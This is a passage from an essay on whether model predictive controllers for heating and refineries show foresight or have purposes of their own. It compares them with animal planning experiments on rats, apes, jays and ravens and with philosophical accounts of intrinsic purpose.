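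The 282 billion combinations for a 24-hour heating plan support Adlam and colleagues on size, but we can infer little about simple settings from what is impossible in complex ones. The cart's table fits in a small memory and gives exactly the same inputs as the planner. It doesn't interpolate naively either. Its 205 regions cover infinitely many positions and speeds, most of which nobody considered individually, and the answer is optimal for each of them. Explicit MPC therefore falls between the two options they describe, a list of memorized cases and a model that runs continuously.

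Adlam and colleagues' stronger claim, that a successful system must already contain a structure that predicts the outcome of each action, depends on the system succeeding in many environments or with many goals. Someone who knows only the gain of 0.6 can't work out how warm the room will be after three units of heat. Adlam and colleagues concede that, outside quantum physics, the distinction between modeling and mapping inputs to outputs is a matter of degree. Their argument is probably best read as the practical claim that, in a complicated world, anything that acts well in enough different situations has to compute ahead because it can't store enough answers.

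### Changing the objective or the plant

Changing the furnace shows the limits of the heat anticipator, and a similar change can test the table. Suppose the price of energy rises and the weight on heating goes from 1 to 4. In case A, the planning controller immediately applies 1.55 instead of 3, while the stored rule still gives 3. With the stronger heater from earlier and a corrected model, the planning controller applies 2.07, and the stored rule again gives 3.

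| Controller | Original problem | Heating weight of 4 | Heater twice as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online MPC | 3 | 1.55 | 2.07, once it has a new model |
| Data-enabled control | 3 | 1.55 | 2.07, once it has new recordings |
| Stored rule, or a network trained on it | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Stored rule with the heating weight as an input | 3 | 1.55 | 3 |

This flexibility test separates systems that behave identically under normal conditions, and we don't have to look inside them to apply it. It offers a way out of the dilemma because foresight could be a matter of behavior, as long as behavior includes what the system *would* do if its objective or the plant were different.

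A standard MPC controller adapts to a new heater only after somebody updates its model. Until then, its first input is also 3.

The other complication is in the last row. For any heating weight $s$, the best first input in the undisturbed room is

$$u_0 = -\frac{2s + 1}{s^2 + 3s + 1}\,x_0$$

A controller with this formula adapts at once to a new energy price, although it contains no model of the room and never computes a future temperature. Even the plain rule $-0.6x_0$ adapts to a new setpoint, because the setpoint is part of the error. Whether a stored rule passes therefore depends on which changes its designers included, and they can always include another. But each addition makes the rule bigger, and for a plant with many inputs and limits it soon becomes unmanageable.

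The phrase "at once" is also vague. Johansen and Grancharova needed 9.7 seconds of computing time for the exact table with 205 regions. If a program recomputed the table whenever the objective changed, the cart would follow the new objective about ten seconds later. Together, the program and the table seem to have whatever foresight the planning controller has, with a delay, even though they only look up answers between changes.

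### Rats and levers

Psychologists use a similar test, called *outcome devaluation*, to find out whether a rat presses a lever because of what it expects to get. Adams and Dickinson published the classic experiment in 1981. Rats earned one kind of food pellet by pressing a lever and received another kind for free. The experimenters then made some rats ill after they ate the earned pellets and others ill after they ate the free ones. Later, all the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything.

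The rats that had come to dislike the earned pellets pressed less. No pellets arrived during the test, so the rats couldn't have learned from it that pressing now produced food they disliked. They apparently combined what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the food. A rat with only a stored habit, such as "press when you see the lever", would have kept pressing.

The same test for a controller is to change the heating weight and look at the very next input. The planning controller passes because it keeps its model and objective separate, so if either changes, it immediately uses the new version with the other. The 0.6 in the stored rule combines the two, so changing the heating weight means recalculating that number.

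Adams also found that rats that had earned many more rewards during training kept pressing the lever after the food was devalued. During training, a single press looked the same in both kinds of rat. Most psychologists therefore accept that identical behavior can come from a habit in one animal and an expectation in another, since the difference shows up when something changes. An overtrained rat may still act on expectations in other situations, but a controller with only a table has no other way to choose its actions.

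Devaluation changes how good an outcome is. *Discovering Agents*, by Kenton and colleagues, instead considers changes in what actions do. It proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions influenced the world in a different way. In the stronger-heater example, a controller that refits its model meets this criterion and a fixed table doesn't. But a system that includes the engineers who would replace the table does adapt, though slowly. Applying the criterion therefore requires deciding where the system ends, and the answer can differ between the box on the wall and the company that maintains it.

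### What a theorem about world models shows

Adlam and colleagues also appeal to a theorem that Richens and colleagues published in 2025. In Adlam and colleagues' summary, any system that can perform long, goal-directed tasks in complex environments must in effect have an accurate predictive model of its environment, however it was built or trained. If this applied to heating controllers, the table would contain a model after all.

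The theorem is about agents that can pursue many different goals, including goals that take many steps. If such an agent succeeds nearly as often as possible, an observer can work out from its choices alone how likely each action is to lead to each result. Suppose that pressing a button lights a lamp 70% of the time, and the agent must choose between two goals for the next ten presses. One is that the lamp lights more than $k$ times, and the other is that it lights at most $k$ times. A competent agent chooses "more than" when $k$ is 6 and "at most" when $k$ is 7. From these choices, an observer can estimate that the probability is about 0.7, and longer series of presses make the estimate more precise.

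The theorem implies nothing about a controller with a single goal. Richens and colleagues also show that agents with only immediate goals need not reveal such a model. In the room, for example, a one-step controller with equal weights has a gain of 0.5, and so does one designed for a heater half as strong, with a heating weight of 0.75. Someone who saw only the measured errors and the resulting inputs couldn't tell which heater either controller was designed for. Doubling the weight on errors would change the gains to 0.67 and 0.8, revealing the difference between the heaters.

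The theorem also doesn't imply that an agent with many goals runs its model. It shows that the agent's choices contain the information, and a huge table with an entry for every goal would contain it too. This fits the idea that a stored rule can contain more or less of a model. The proportional rule has one number, and nothing about the heater can be worked out from it. The rule for the cold night has two, 0.6 and 0.2. Someone could calculate from those two numbers that one unit of heat warms the room by one degree, if they knew that the objective weighted both steps equally and had separate terms for errors and heating.

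## Tests of foresight from animal research applied to a heating controller

Psychologists who study animals have also long had to decide what counts as foresight. Geese fly south before winter, but this doesn't show that they think about winter. Researchers therefore designed tests to separate planning from instinct and habit, and the same tests can be applied to a heating controller.

### A building that stores heat or cold

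Brick and concrete hold heat for hours. On a summer night, when the air is cool and electricity is often cheap, a controller can cool an office building more than anyone needs at the time, so the building needs less cooling the next afternoon. In winter, it can warm a building before a cold morning or a rise in the electricity price. Engineers have tried this for decades. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) cites a demonstration from 2002.

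Pergantis and colleagues estimated that the Indiana controller reduced the energy used for heating by 19%, with a 95% confidence interval of 13% to 24%. *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings* reports a more recent trial, in which a controller heated an occupied home for three six-day periods in 2026. The user sets a budget, in kelvin-hours, for how far and how long the home may fall below a minimum temperature. One kelvin-hour is one degree below the minimum for one hour. With a small budget, the controller heated often and kept the home close to the minimum. With a larger budget, it used almost no heating in the last three days, but the weather was mild by then. The trial gives no estimate of savings, and comparing energy use between the three periods would be weak evidence of them because the weather differed.

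*Adjacent Heat Transfer Effects Can Bias Savings Estimates* (2026) addresses another weakness of trials in a few rooms of a large building. If a controller lets its rooms cool at night, heat can flow in from the rooms next door, where other equipment supplies it, so the controller seems to save more than it does. A detached house with one controller largely avoids this problem. But a test of foresight depends less on savings than on whether the controller acts before the need arises, as the Indiana controller did when it preheated the house.

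### Acting for a need that hasn't arisen

According to the *Bischof-Köhler hypothesis*, only humans can act for a future need that differs from their present one. Other animals may store food or build nests, but on this view instinct or a present motive drives them. Many researchers therefore count behavior as planning only if it serves a need the animal doesn't have yet. Science News' *Bird Plans* gives the example of a cat waiting at a mouse hole, which doesn't qualify because the cat is already hunting.

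The controller can meet this condition in a rather extreme form. Suppose the two-step room from earlier is one degree too cold, and the forecast is for a hot spell that will add six degrees at the second step. The equipment can heat or cool. The best first input is

$$u_0 = -0.6\,(-1) - 0.2\,(6) = -0.6$$

so the controller *cools* a room that is already too cold. This makes the error −1.6 after the first step, but the total cost is 12.6. Heating by 0.6, which the same rule would give without the forecast, would lead to a cost of 16.2 even with the best second input.

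Whether this refutes the hypothesis for controllers depends on what corresponds to a present motive. If it is the temperature error, the controller acts contrary to its present motive. If it is the objective function, the motive is the same now as it will be in the hot spell, because the controller minimizes the same formula throughout. But people can also be described as having a constant motive. Someone who packs a sandwich after a large breakfast presumably has a standing wish not to go hungry, and we still call packing the sandwich planning.

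The stored rule, which has no model of the room, also gives −0.6. So passing this test doesn't show that a system predicts the outcome of its action.

### The spoon test and the apes

The psychologist Endel Tulving proposed a test based on an Estonian children's story. A girl dreams of a party with chocolate pudding, but she can't eat any because she has no spoon. The next night, she takes a spoon to bed. In the *spoon test*, an animal that has met a problem before gets the chance to take an object that would help with it. The animal can't use the object at that time and place, but it will meet the problem again elsewhere.

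Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call gave apes a test of this kind in *Apes save tools for future use* (2006). They trained five bonobos and five orangutans to use a tool to get a treat from an apparatus, as Scientific American reported. *What can associative learning do for planning?* (Lind, 2018) describes the rest of the procedure. While the apparatus was blocked, an ape could choose from one tool that worked and three that didn't. The experimenters then sent the ape to a waiting room and cleared away everything it had left behind. When it returned an hour later, it could get the treat only if it had taken the right tool and brought it back. The first experiment had 16 trials with this delay, and the second had 12 with a delay of 14 hours. In both, the apes saved suitable tools more often than the baseline level. A third experiment showed that they didn't need to see the apparatus while choosing.

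The controller's tools could be four valves, one that fills a hot-water tank and three that do nothing. A step test would replace the apes' training. If the heat pump will be off later, the controller can open the useful valve an hour ahead and draw on the tank when the house needs heat. With a 12-hour horizon, it would fail the 14-hour version of the test because its predictions would end before the tank became useful. Lengthening the horizon, which is one number in the program, would correct this, provided the tank holds its heat long enough.

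Mulcahy and Call also wanted to rule out the possibility that the apes had only learned to associate picking up the tool with food. In a fourth experiment, apes that hadn't taken part in the earlier ones got a treat for bringing the tool back, without having to use it. Science News' *Mental Leap* reports that two of the four never brought it and the other two seldom did. Lind puts the success rate at 2 in 16. Mulcahy and Call took the difference from the earlier experiments to show that the successful apes had planned to *use* the tool.

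To apply the same control to a heating controller, a technician could disconnect the tank from the radiators but secretly warm the house whenever the tank is full. A controller with a fixed model in which the tank heats nothing will leave the tank empty, much as the apes left the tool behind. A controller that refits its model might discover that a warm house follows a full tank, provided it sometimes fills the tank, and it would then start filling the tank on purpose. The control would therefore exclude the controller that learns more, which seems backwards because filling the tank does lead to a warm house.

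### Jays and breakfast

In 2007, Nicola Clayton and colleagues at Cambridge published an experiment with western scrub-jays, birds that hide food and come back for it. Mongabay's *Birds plan for the future* (2007) describes how eight jays spent alternate mornings in two compartments. They got breakfast in only one of them, and could eat freely for the rest of the day. After several days, the experimenters gave the jays food in the evening that they could store in either compartment. The jays stored more of it where they had gone without breakfast. In another experiment, each compartment offered a different kind of food in the morning, and the birds tended to store in each one the kind it would lack.

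The birds had no earlier chance to learn that storing food in a particular compartment would benefit them the next day, so past reward can't explain their choice. They might still have followed a simpler rule, such as storing food in places they associated with hunger. The experiment with two kinds of food makes that explanation less likely, but a rule such as "store what this place usually lacks" would explain both results.

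An equivalent test could use a building with two rooms, where the heating in the north room fails on some mornings and the controller can store heat there the evening before. If an engineer enters the outage as a constraint, with a maximum heating power of zero from six to nine, the controller will warm the north room in advance on the first occasion, although no one has rewarded it for storing heat. The controller would therefore pass a test designed to rule out reinforced habits.

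The jays had no such schedule, however, and had to learn from a few mornings which compartment would leave them hungry. A standard controller fails if it has to learn about the outages itself, because refitting its model of the room doesn't help it predict when the boiler will break down. So a requirement to learn the problem from experience excludes the standard controller, but not a version with a few extra lines of code that record when the heating has failed in each room.

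Later results with animals are mixed. According to *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, Canada jays failed the breakfast test. In tests of whether animals act against their present motivation, scrub-jays, Eurasian jays and squirrel monkeys succeeded, while rats and rhesus macaques seemed to fail. The review also describes a failed replication and continuing disagreement about whether these experiments show human-like foresight. Part of the disagreement is about specialization, because a jay might have evolved to store food well without being able to plan anything else.

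### Ravens with stones and tokens

Kabadayi and Osvath, in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (2017), tried to avoid that objection by giving ravens two tasks that wild ravens don't face: dropping a stone into an apparatus to release food, and trading a token, a bottle cap, with a person for food. Four of the five hand-raised ravens took part in each task. Before the tests, they had at least five learning trials with the stone and 35 with the token, and a chance to learn that various other objects were useless.

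The birds then chose from a tray in a different place, before the apparatus or the trading partner was available. In two of the four experiments, the tray also held a piece of food less attractive than the later reward.

| Delay before use | Small food reward on the tray | Stone chosen | Token chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | No | 50 of 56 | 143 of 144 |
| 17 hours | No | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 |
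| 15 minutes | Yes | 31 of 42 | 41 of 56 |
| Almost none | Yes | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 |

By guessing, the ravens would have chosen correctly about a quarter of the time in the first two rows and a fifth of the time in the others. They also had to hold on to the objects and use them, which they usually did. After 17 hours, they used the stone in 16 of 18 trials and exchanged the token in 23 of 24.

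Kabadayi and Osvath gave especially heavy weight to first trials, because a bird facing a problem for the first time can't yet have formed a habit of solving it. In the eight first trials, four in each of two tasks, the birds chose the useful object every time and later used it in six. Kabadayi and Osvath also argued that the last two rows show sensitivity to time. If the object had become attractive in itself, the ravens should have chosen it equally often after either delay.

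The controller easily passes the equivalents of these tests. It plans as well on its first evening as it does a year later. It accepts discomfort and heating costs now to avoid larger ones later, which corresponds to refusing the small piece of food. It is also sensitive to delay, preparing less for a distant cold spell than for a near one, but so is a device that stores only a fixed coefficient for each forecast step.

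The heating controller can't barter, because it can't handle objects and its model contains only temperatures and heating power. A requirement to plan in unrelated areas would therefore exclude it, along with nearly every other MPC controller. The method is general, since the same optimization software can run a distillation column, but an engineer has to supply the new model.

It isn't clear that foresight has to be general, though. A jay that could plan only its breakfast would still be planning. Generality is useful evidence in ravens because it makes an inherited, special-purpose rule a less likely explanation for their behavior, but treating it as a requirement for foresight would need a separate argument.

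### Lind's learner without a model

Lind's simulations suggest that the ape and raven experiments may not require planning even in the animals. Simple associative learning can connect a response to a reward that follows immediately, but has trouble with a stone that is useful only later. Lind used a model with an additional memory. It stores a value $v$ for each action in each situation, and a value $w$ for being in the situation at all. If an animal in situation $S$ performs action $B$ and ends up in situation $S'$, the two values change by

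$$\Delta v_{S\to B} = \alpha\,(u_{S'} + w_{S'} - v_{S\to B}), \qquad \Delta w_S = \alpha\,(u_{S'} + w_{S'} - w_S)$$

Here $u$ is a situation's inborn value, which is 6 for the good food and 0 for a stone. The learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.2 in the simulations, so each value moves a fifth of the way towards the value of whatever came next.

This lets value spread backwards from the food. Suppose all situation values start at zero, and a simulated raven repeatedly takes the stone, reaches the apparatus and gets the food. On the first round, the value of the apparatus rises to 1.2. On the second, some of this value passes to the stone, which rises to 0.24, and then to 0.62 on the third. After many rounds, the stone's value approaches 6. The stone has become rewarding in itself, as the click does for an animal trained with a clicker. Taking the stone gains value in a similar way, and the raven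 chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^v$, where $v$ is the action's value. If taking the stone has a value of 4 and taking each of three useless objects has a value of 0, the raven takes the stone about 95% of the time.

Lind ran 500 simulated animals through each procedure. They chose the useful objects well above chance, and the simulated ravens did better than the simulated apes, as in the real experiments. The ravens had more training and had learned beforehand that the other objects were useless. Like the real ravens, the simulated ones did worse when the small food reward was available and the delay was long, but were nearly perfect when the delay was short. Without the value $w$, the simulated animals failed and came to prefer the small reward.

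The learner never represents the apparatus as it will be in 15 minutes, and Lind says explicitly that such models can't simulate different outcomes. A system like this has no predictive model, yet it meets another undemanding criterion, a definition of flexible planning that Osvath and Kabadayi gave in reply to critics. The definition requires decisions about futures beyond what the animal currently perceives, in areas for which it has no predisposition.

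First trials don't settle the matter either. A raven has already exchanged the token for food 35 times before its first test with it, so the token already has a high value. *Great apes can defer exchange*, a study in which chimpanzees and orangutans saved objects to trade for food, similarly acknowledges that after so much training, the apes may have selected the object only because it was a heavily reinforced stimulus.

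Still, Lind showed that associative learning could produce these results, which is weaker than showing that it did. The simulations underestimated the ravens' success with the stone and overestimated how often the apes in Mulcahy and Call's fourth experiment would bring back the tool. They also don't cover the jays, because the model doesn't include hunger or other changing motives. Lind recommends running such tests without rewards, as experimenters do in outcome devaluation.

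Lind's learner resembles the controller with the stored rule, because it can't use its stored numbers to predict what its actions will do. It still passes the tests given to the ravens, so those tests don't reliably distinguish a planner from a system with well-chosen stored values.

### What an index can represent

Christoph Hoerl and Teresa McCormack have a different reason for doubting that animals think about the future. In *Thinking in and about time* (2018), they distinguish two systems for dealing with time. *Temporal updating* maintains a model of the world as it is now and changes it when new information arrives. *Temporal reasoning* also represents other times. Hoerl and McCormack think that adult humans have both systems and other animals have only the first.

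*Temporal updating, temporal reasoning, and the domain of time* (2019), a reply to commentators, gives the example of a dog that buries a bone and later digs it up. The dog may remember burying the bone and infer that it is still there. But it is enough for the dog to have represented a bone at that spot ever since burying it, which doesn't require it to represent the past. Timers can produce more complicated behavior in the same way. A hummingbird that returns to a flower once it has refilled with nectar may have a timer that switches its representation of the flower from "empty" to "full", without representing when it last fed.

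A thermostat does less than temporal updating requires, but the stored heating rule fits that description fairly well. The rule uses the present error and, in the cold-night version, a few forecast figures multiplied by fixed coefficients. The planning controller instead computes a temperature for step $k+1$, uses that to compute one for $k+2$, and so on, which raises the question of whether it is reasoning about time.

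Hoerl and McCormack say that temporal reasoning includes thinking in terms of past, present and future, understanding that events happen at particular times that never return, and using the order of events to work out what is true now. The controller has something like the first ability, since entry $k+1$ always concerns the next step, and it also uses order. A refinery controller with a step-response model predicts a column's output from how many minutes ago an operator changed each input, so it represents past events as past in a limited way.

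A basic controller does less well with particular times. It discards its old predictions whenever it plans again, so it never links the sixth entry in its six o'clock plan to the fifth entry in its seven o'clock plan, though both are predictions for the same midnight. A program that downloads weather forecasts has to match their hours to a clock, but it doesn't need to keep its earlier predictions for a particular night.

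So the index $k+1$ falls outside temporal updating, but gives the controller only part of temporal reasoning. Engineers read the index as a time, and it also determines how the computer uses the number. The computer calculates the sixth temperature by applying the model of the room to the fifth, and each application corresponds to one hour of cooling and heating. This is a better reason to call the index a representation of a later time than the controller's sensitivity to order, because the controller with the stored rule is sensitive to order too. Both controllers apply 2.4 instead of 0.8 if the four-degree loss comes at the first step instead of the second.

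If Hoerl and McCormack are right about animals, the controller represents later times, unlike a raven. Few people would conclude that the controller has more foresight than the raven. Either representing later times matters less for foresight than it seems to, or Hoerl and McCormack have underestimated ravens.

Osvath and Kabadayi argued that ravens must represent more than the tool and its value, because the delay affects what they choose. Hoerl and McCormack reply that in the condition with almost no delay, the ravens had just walked past the apparatus or the trading partner, so the reward was closer in space as well as in time. But even an effect of delay alone wouldn't show that ravens represent the future, because experience with long delays could make the tool less valuable to a bird that doesn't represent any future moment. Osvath and Kabadayi also suggest that animals might "implicitly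 represent time, without representing time as such."

Pan and Carruthers asked how updating could explain the behavior of hummingbirds, which seem to know how long a flower takes to refill. Hoerl and McCormack answered that the states of the bird's timer become associated with "empty" and "full" through repeated visits. This doesn't explain how the timer comes to match the flower, but an account on which the bird represents elapsed time has to explain that too. Kaufmann and Cahen pointed to male orangutans, whose evening calls predict which way they will travel the next day. Hoerl and McCormack answered that a male only needs to choose a distant place and remember that choice overnight, which doesn't require representing tomorrow.

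Redshaw, Bulley and Suddendorf (2019), in *Thinking about thinking about time*, stress that people know their ideas of the future are only ideas, so they can allow for being wrong and prepare for several possibilities. A standard controller uses a single forecast and doesn't allow for error. Yet preparing for several possibilities isn't enough to show this knowledge. Suppose the cold night is equally likely to bring a loss of four degrees or no loss. A controller that plans for both possibilities, and allows for choosing the second input later, heats by 0.4 at the first step. A controller that uses only the average forecast, a loss of two degrees, also heats by 0.4.

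### Why a pass means less for a machine

Each of these tests rules out other explanations. When a raven saves a token overnight, instinct is unlikely because wild ravens don't trade with people, and a habit of saving tokens is unlikely on the first trial. Planning then looks like a good explanation, but only because we assume ravens have no other way to get the right answer.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that an animal can plan, and that an animal that plans would pass the test 80% of the time and one that doesn't would pass 20% of the time. If the animal passes, the probability that it plans rises to 80%. If Lind persuades us that an associative learner would pass 60% of the time, the same result raises the probability to only about 57%.

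A machine built to pass the test will almost certainly pass with or without foresight, so passing leaves the probability that it has foresight at about 50%. An engineer can store the useful valve in a table, add a line about broken boilers or write a rule that discounts distant cold spells. A raven is unlikely to have any of these by accident, so the experimenters had no reason to control for them. Failure is equally uninformative if the controller fails only because it lacks a body part the test requires, such as a beak. We can read the controller's program to find out whether it computes later temperatures, and the remaining disagreement is then about what foresight requires.

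## Whether the controller's objective is a purpose of its own

An MPC controller could have foresight even if its objective function is not a purpose of its own. A ship's navigator uses foresight to plan a route around a storm, even if the shipowner chose the port. If the controller has foresight, it may be in the same position, since it works out how to reach targets that someone else set. But the navigator also has ends that the owner didn't supply, such as getting home alive, and it isn't obvious that the controller has any ends of its own.

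### Who sets the targets in a refinery

Qin and Badgwell describe MPC as one layer in a hierarchy of control functions, each working at a different pace. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes much the same layers.

| Layer | Typical pace | What it decides | Where its targets come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and scheduling | Days or longer | What to produce, where and when | The firm's economic plans |
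| Real-time optimizer | An hour to a day | The most profitable steady operating point | Planning and scheduling |
| MPC | About a minute | How to move a unit towards that point within its limits | The optimizer or an operator |
| Single-loop controllers | About a second | How far to open each valve | MPC |

People do much of the planning and scheduling above the controller. According to *A Unified Planning and Scheduling Platform for Refining Operations* (2016), an economics department typically plans with a commercial optimization program, while the refinery draws up its schedule separately, mostly by simulation. Darby, Harmse and Nikolaou explain in *MPC* that these decisions typically go to the operator, who has to act on them, unless the plant has a real-time optimizer that sends targets to the controller. A plan doesn't translate directly into targets, because the preference between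 gasoline and diesel differs between winter and summer, and a late shipment or a full product tank can change what the plant should do today.

Before an MPC controller plans its inputs, it usually solves a small, separate optimization problem to find the best steady operating point within the limits. In that sense it picks its own setpoints, although people supply the prices and limits. The solutions can be hard to follow. *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers* notes that the engineers and operators who look after such controllers often have to interpret these solutions.

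MPC also sets targets for other controllers. It may send a temperature setpoint to a single-loop controller, which sends a flow setpoint to another, which moves a valve. The last controller's goal is to hold the flow at its setpoint, but the flow is only a means of controlling the temperature, and the temperature is only a means of controlling product quality, which is MPC's goal. Few people would say that holding a certain flow is the last controller's own purpose. MPC is two levels higher, but it also receives its targets from above.

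Operators can overrule all of this by switching the controller off. Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues warn in *Model Predictive Control in Industry* that an operator may do so whenever the controller's actions don't make sense to them, and may leave it off for the rest of the shift. In their example, two steam pressures control two moisture readings on a paper machine. When a disturbance pushes both readings off target and one steam pressure reaches its limit, MPC lets one reading fall below its setpoint to bring the other closer to target. An operator used to separate control loops may think the controller has overreacted. In *Switching off*, Boder advises the industry on how to keep operators from turning MPC off. When it is off, the single-loop controllers keep the plant running, sometimes in a different arrangement.

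The controller doesn't choose its ultimate targets, and it can't prevent anyone from changing them. This alone doesn't show that it has no purpose of its own. People don't choose to be hungry, and employees pursue sales targets that a manager can change.

### Pursuing a goal that is not there

The case for purpose starts from a weakness in the cybernetic account. Rosenblueth and colleagues explained feedback behavior as movement corrected by signals from the goal. The philosopher Israel Scheffler objected in 1959 that the goal may be absent, or the behavior may never reach it. If a prospector digs where there is no gold, no signals from gold can guide the digging, and neither can a find that never happens.

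A stored target avoids this problem. Suppose the room from earlier loses three degrees at every step and its heater can replace only two. The room gets a degree colder each time, and the controller keeps heating at full power towards a target temperature the room never reaches. A number in the computer's memory causes the heating, together with predicted errors and a formula that gives them a cost, so the missing temperature doesn't have to act backwards in time. The argument for purpose is then that a system acts for a purpose if a represented future state, with a cost or value attached, selects its present action, and that an MPC controller meets this condition.

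The argument explains how something can act for the sake of a state that never comes about. But Scheffler's objection supports prediction less than it seems to, because an ordinary thermostat also stores its setpoint. If a door were left open, the thermostat would keep the furnace on all night without predicting anything.

Behavior can even persist without a stored target. In *The Role of Anticipation in Cognition*, Riegler describes how a greylag goose uses its bill to roll a stray egg back into its nest. If somebody takes the egg away halfway through, the goose carries on until its bill reaches the edge of the nest. Riegler regards this as an inborn pattern that, once triggered, runs to its end. A fixed pattern can therefore outlast its goal as well as a plan can. Unlike the goose, the controller adjusts to new information. It would stop heating for a cold front as soon as the weather service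 withdrew the forecast.

Scheffler raised the further problem that the same behavior may fit several goals. Abel and colleagues point to a classical result about inferring goals from behavior, that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with anything a system does. Zanon and Bemporad similarly show that every stabilizing linear rule is optimal for infinitely many objectives. With an MPC controller, we can at least read the program to see which formula it minimizes.

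The formula isn't a reliable list of purposes, though, because many of its weights are there only to make the controller behave well. Forbes and colleagues show how a simple controller responds to a new setpoint under five different penalties on moving its input, from 0.1 to 1,000. Even without the two most aggressive settings, the engineer has to pick a value between 10 and 1,000, largely by trial and error. An engineer who picks 100 does so because the resulting curve looks right, and the number doesn't measure any actual loss from moving a valve.

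The program adds a term for the target, such as a certain moisture in the paper, to a penalty on movement, and nothing in it marks one as an end and the other as an aid. The engineers surely see the target as the real purpose and the penalty as only a help in reaching it smoothly, but to draw that distinction we have to ask what the people who wrote the formula wanted. The controller has a purpose in the sense that a represented goal directs what it does, but this is not yet a reason to call the purpose its own.

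### Whose good the objective serves

Daniel Nicholson drew a distinction in 2013 that many biologists and philosophers use against machines. As López-Díaz and Gershenson report it, the purpose of a hammer, a thermostat or an engine is *external*, because a user or designer assigns it. An organism's purpose is *intrinsic*, because its parts help to maintain the whole in which those parts can go on working. Applied to the controller, the argument runs:

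1. A purpose is a system's own only if pursuing it helps to maintain that system.
2. Controlling a refinery or a house serves the people who use it and does not maintain the controller.
3. So the controller's purpose is not its own.

The claim about whom the controller serves is true of ordinary controllers, but the requirement of self-maintenance is too strong. Mountaineers risk their lives for a summit, and parents go without sleep for a baby, yet these purposes are clearly their own. A more careful version says that only systems organized to maintain themselves can have purposes of their own, whatever those purposes are. This includes the mountaineer and excludes the controller, but it doesn't explain why digestion and a heartbeat should make climbing a mountain someone's own purpose. López-Díaz and Gershenson treat intrinsic purpose as one dimension among several, and say it isn't enough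 by itself to separate every organism from every possible machine.

The relevant difference between an organism and a controller may be that things can go well or badly for an organism. Mark Bedau argued in the early 1990s that explaining something by its purpose partly means saying that the outcome is good. In their 2009 definition of agency, Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde derived an agent's norms from the conditions it needs to keep existing. The argument is then that a system has purposes of its own only if something can be good or bad for it, which is not true of a controller.

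When we say that rust is bad for a car, we seem to mean that it makes the car less useful to its owner. The difference is clearer if we suppose that a programmer mistakenly reverses the sign of the objective function, so that the heating controller makes the room as uncomfortable as its limits allow. The controller would run as smoothly as before, and nothing inside it would be worse off. If a drug reversed a person's desire for warmth, they would shiver, get ill and find that the new desire conflicted with most of their others, whereas the controller has nothing else for its new objective to conflict with.

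This is the strongest of the arguments against the controller. It requires only that something could be good or bad for people, not that they pursue only what is good for them, which smokers don't. But its defenders have to explain what makes anything good for a bacterium, which presumably feels nothing. If they say that some conditions are good for the bacterium because they keep it in existence, then a machine that had to keep itself in existence would have a good of its own too. If they say that only a being with feelings has a good of its own, then bacteria and plants have no purposes, and the controller's failure to maintain itself wasn't the reason for excluding it.

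López-Díaz and Gershenson put the weight on where the anticipation comes from. They distinguish *goal-directedness*, which is activity biased towards keeping a system viable, from *agency*. Agency begins when such a system has an *endogenous* anticipatory structure, meaning one that arises within its own organization, and uses it to adjust how it deals with its surroundings. This suggests the following argument:

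1. A system is an agent only if its ability to anticipate belongs to an organization that it produces and maintains itself.
2. Engineers install the controller's predictive model and maintain it.
3. So the model doesn't make the controller an agent.

The answer depends on whether "endogenous" refers to origin or to upkeep. A transplanted kidney comes from outside, but the recipient's blood keeps it alive, and after a while it would be odd to deny that it is the recipient's kidney. If a predictive module could become part of a system in the same way, its outside origin wouldn't matter. Ordinary MPC is not endogenous in either sense, because it also depends on people for upkeep. Forbes and colleagues explain that a controller's performance declines as raw materials change and equipment wears out. They suggest that operators check it daily or weekly and engineers monthly or quarterly. In a survey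 of MPC users in Japan that they cite, 33% called dealing with declining performance a major problem. The heating software that refits its own model does a little of this upkeep, but people still have to replace its computer.

Even if this argument succeeds, it denies the controller only agency. López-Díaz and Gershenson accept that such a regulator may still predict.

### Ends that somebody else installed

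An obvious reply to all these arguments is that human ends come from outside too. People got hunger and a fear of heights from evolution, without choosing them, and got more ends from their parents and schools. If an end that comes from outside can't be one's own, people have hardly any ends of their own.

Sheepdogs were bred to herd, and they serve the shepherd when they round up sheep, yet they still seem to want to herd. So an end isn't external just because it came from someone's design or is useful to someone else. This undercuts the usual way of distinguishing our purposes from the controller's objective, which is that the refinery's engineers have ends for the controller to serve, whereas evolution isn't a designer and has no ends for us to serve. The dog must differ from the controller in some other way, such as having feelings or a body of its own to look after.

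How something was designed also doesn't settle what it does now. Suppose the owner of a house dies in autumn and nobody cancels the electricity. The controller keeps heating the empty rooms to the old setpoint all winter, though this no longer serves any user. Yet it would be strange to conclude that the purpose passed to the controller when the owner died, since removing the external purpose doesn't create an intrinsic one.

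Engineers could, however, design a controller to maintain its own operation to some extent. Suppose the controller in the cold room, which starts five degrees below the setpoint, runs on a nearly empty battery. The supply can deliver three units of power per step. If one unit charges the battery during the first step, the controller can run for the rest of the example. Otherwise, both the controller and the heating stop after the first step. The objective still counts only temperature errors and heating.

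| Horizon | Lowest cost if it charges the battery first | Lowest cost if all the power goes to heating |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps | 17.5 | 17 |
| Three steps | 18.4 | 21 |

With a horizon of two steps, the controller lets its battery run out, because the extra heat now is worth more than the ability to heat once more. With three steps, it charges the battery. Its objective doesn't include keeping itself running, so it plans to charge only when that helps keep the room warm.

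An engineer could try to make staying powered an end in itself by adding a penalty for running out of charge. A penalty of 1 is enough to make the controller charge its battery with either horizon. It would be surprising if adding one number to a formula turned an external purpose into an intrinsic one, and an organizational account can explain why it doesn't. A bacterium continually rebuilds the enzymes and membrane that make this rebuilding possible. The controller only keeps its battery charged, and people have to maintain its processor, wiring and program.

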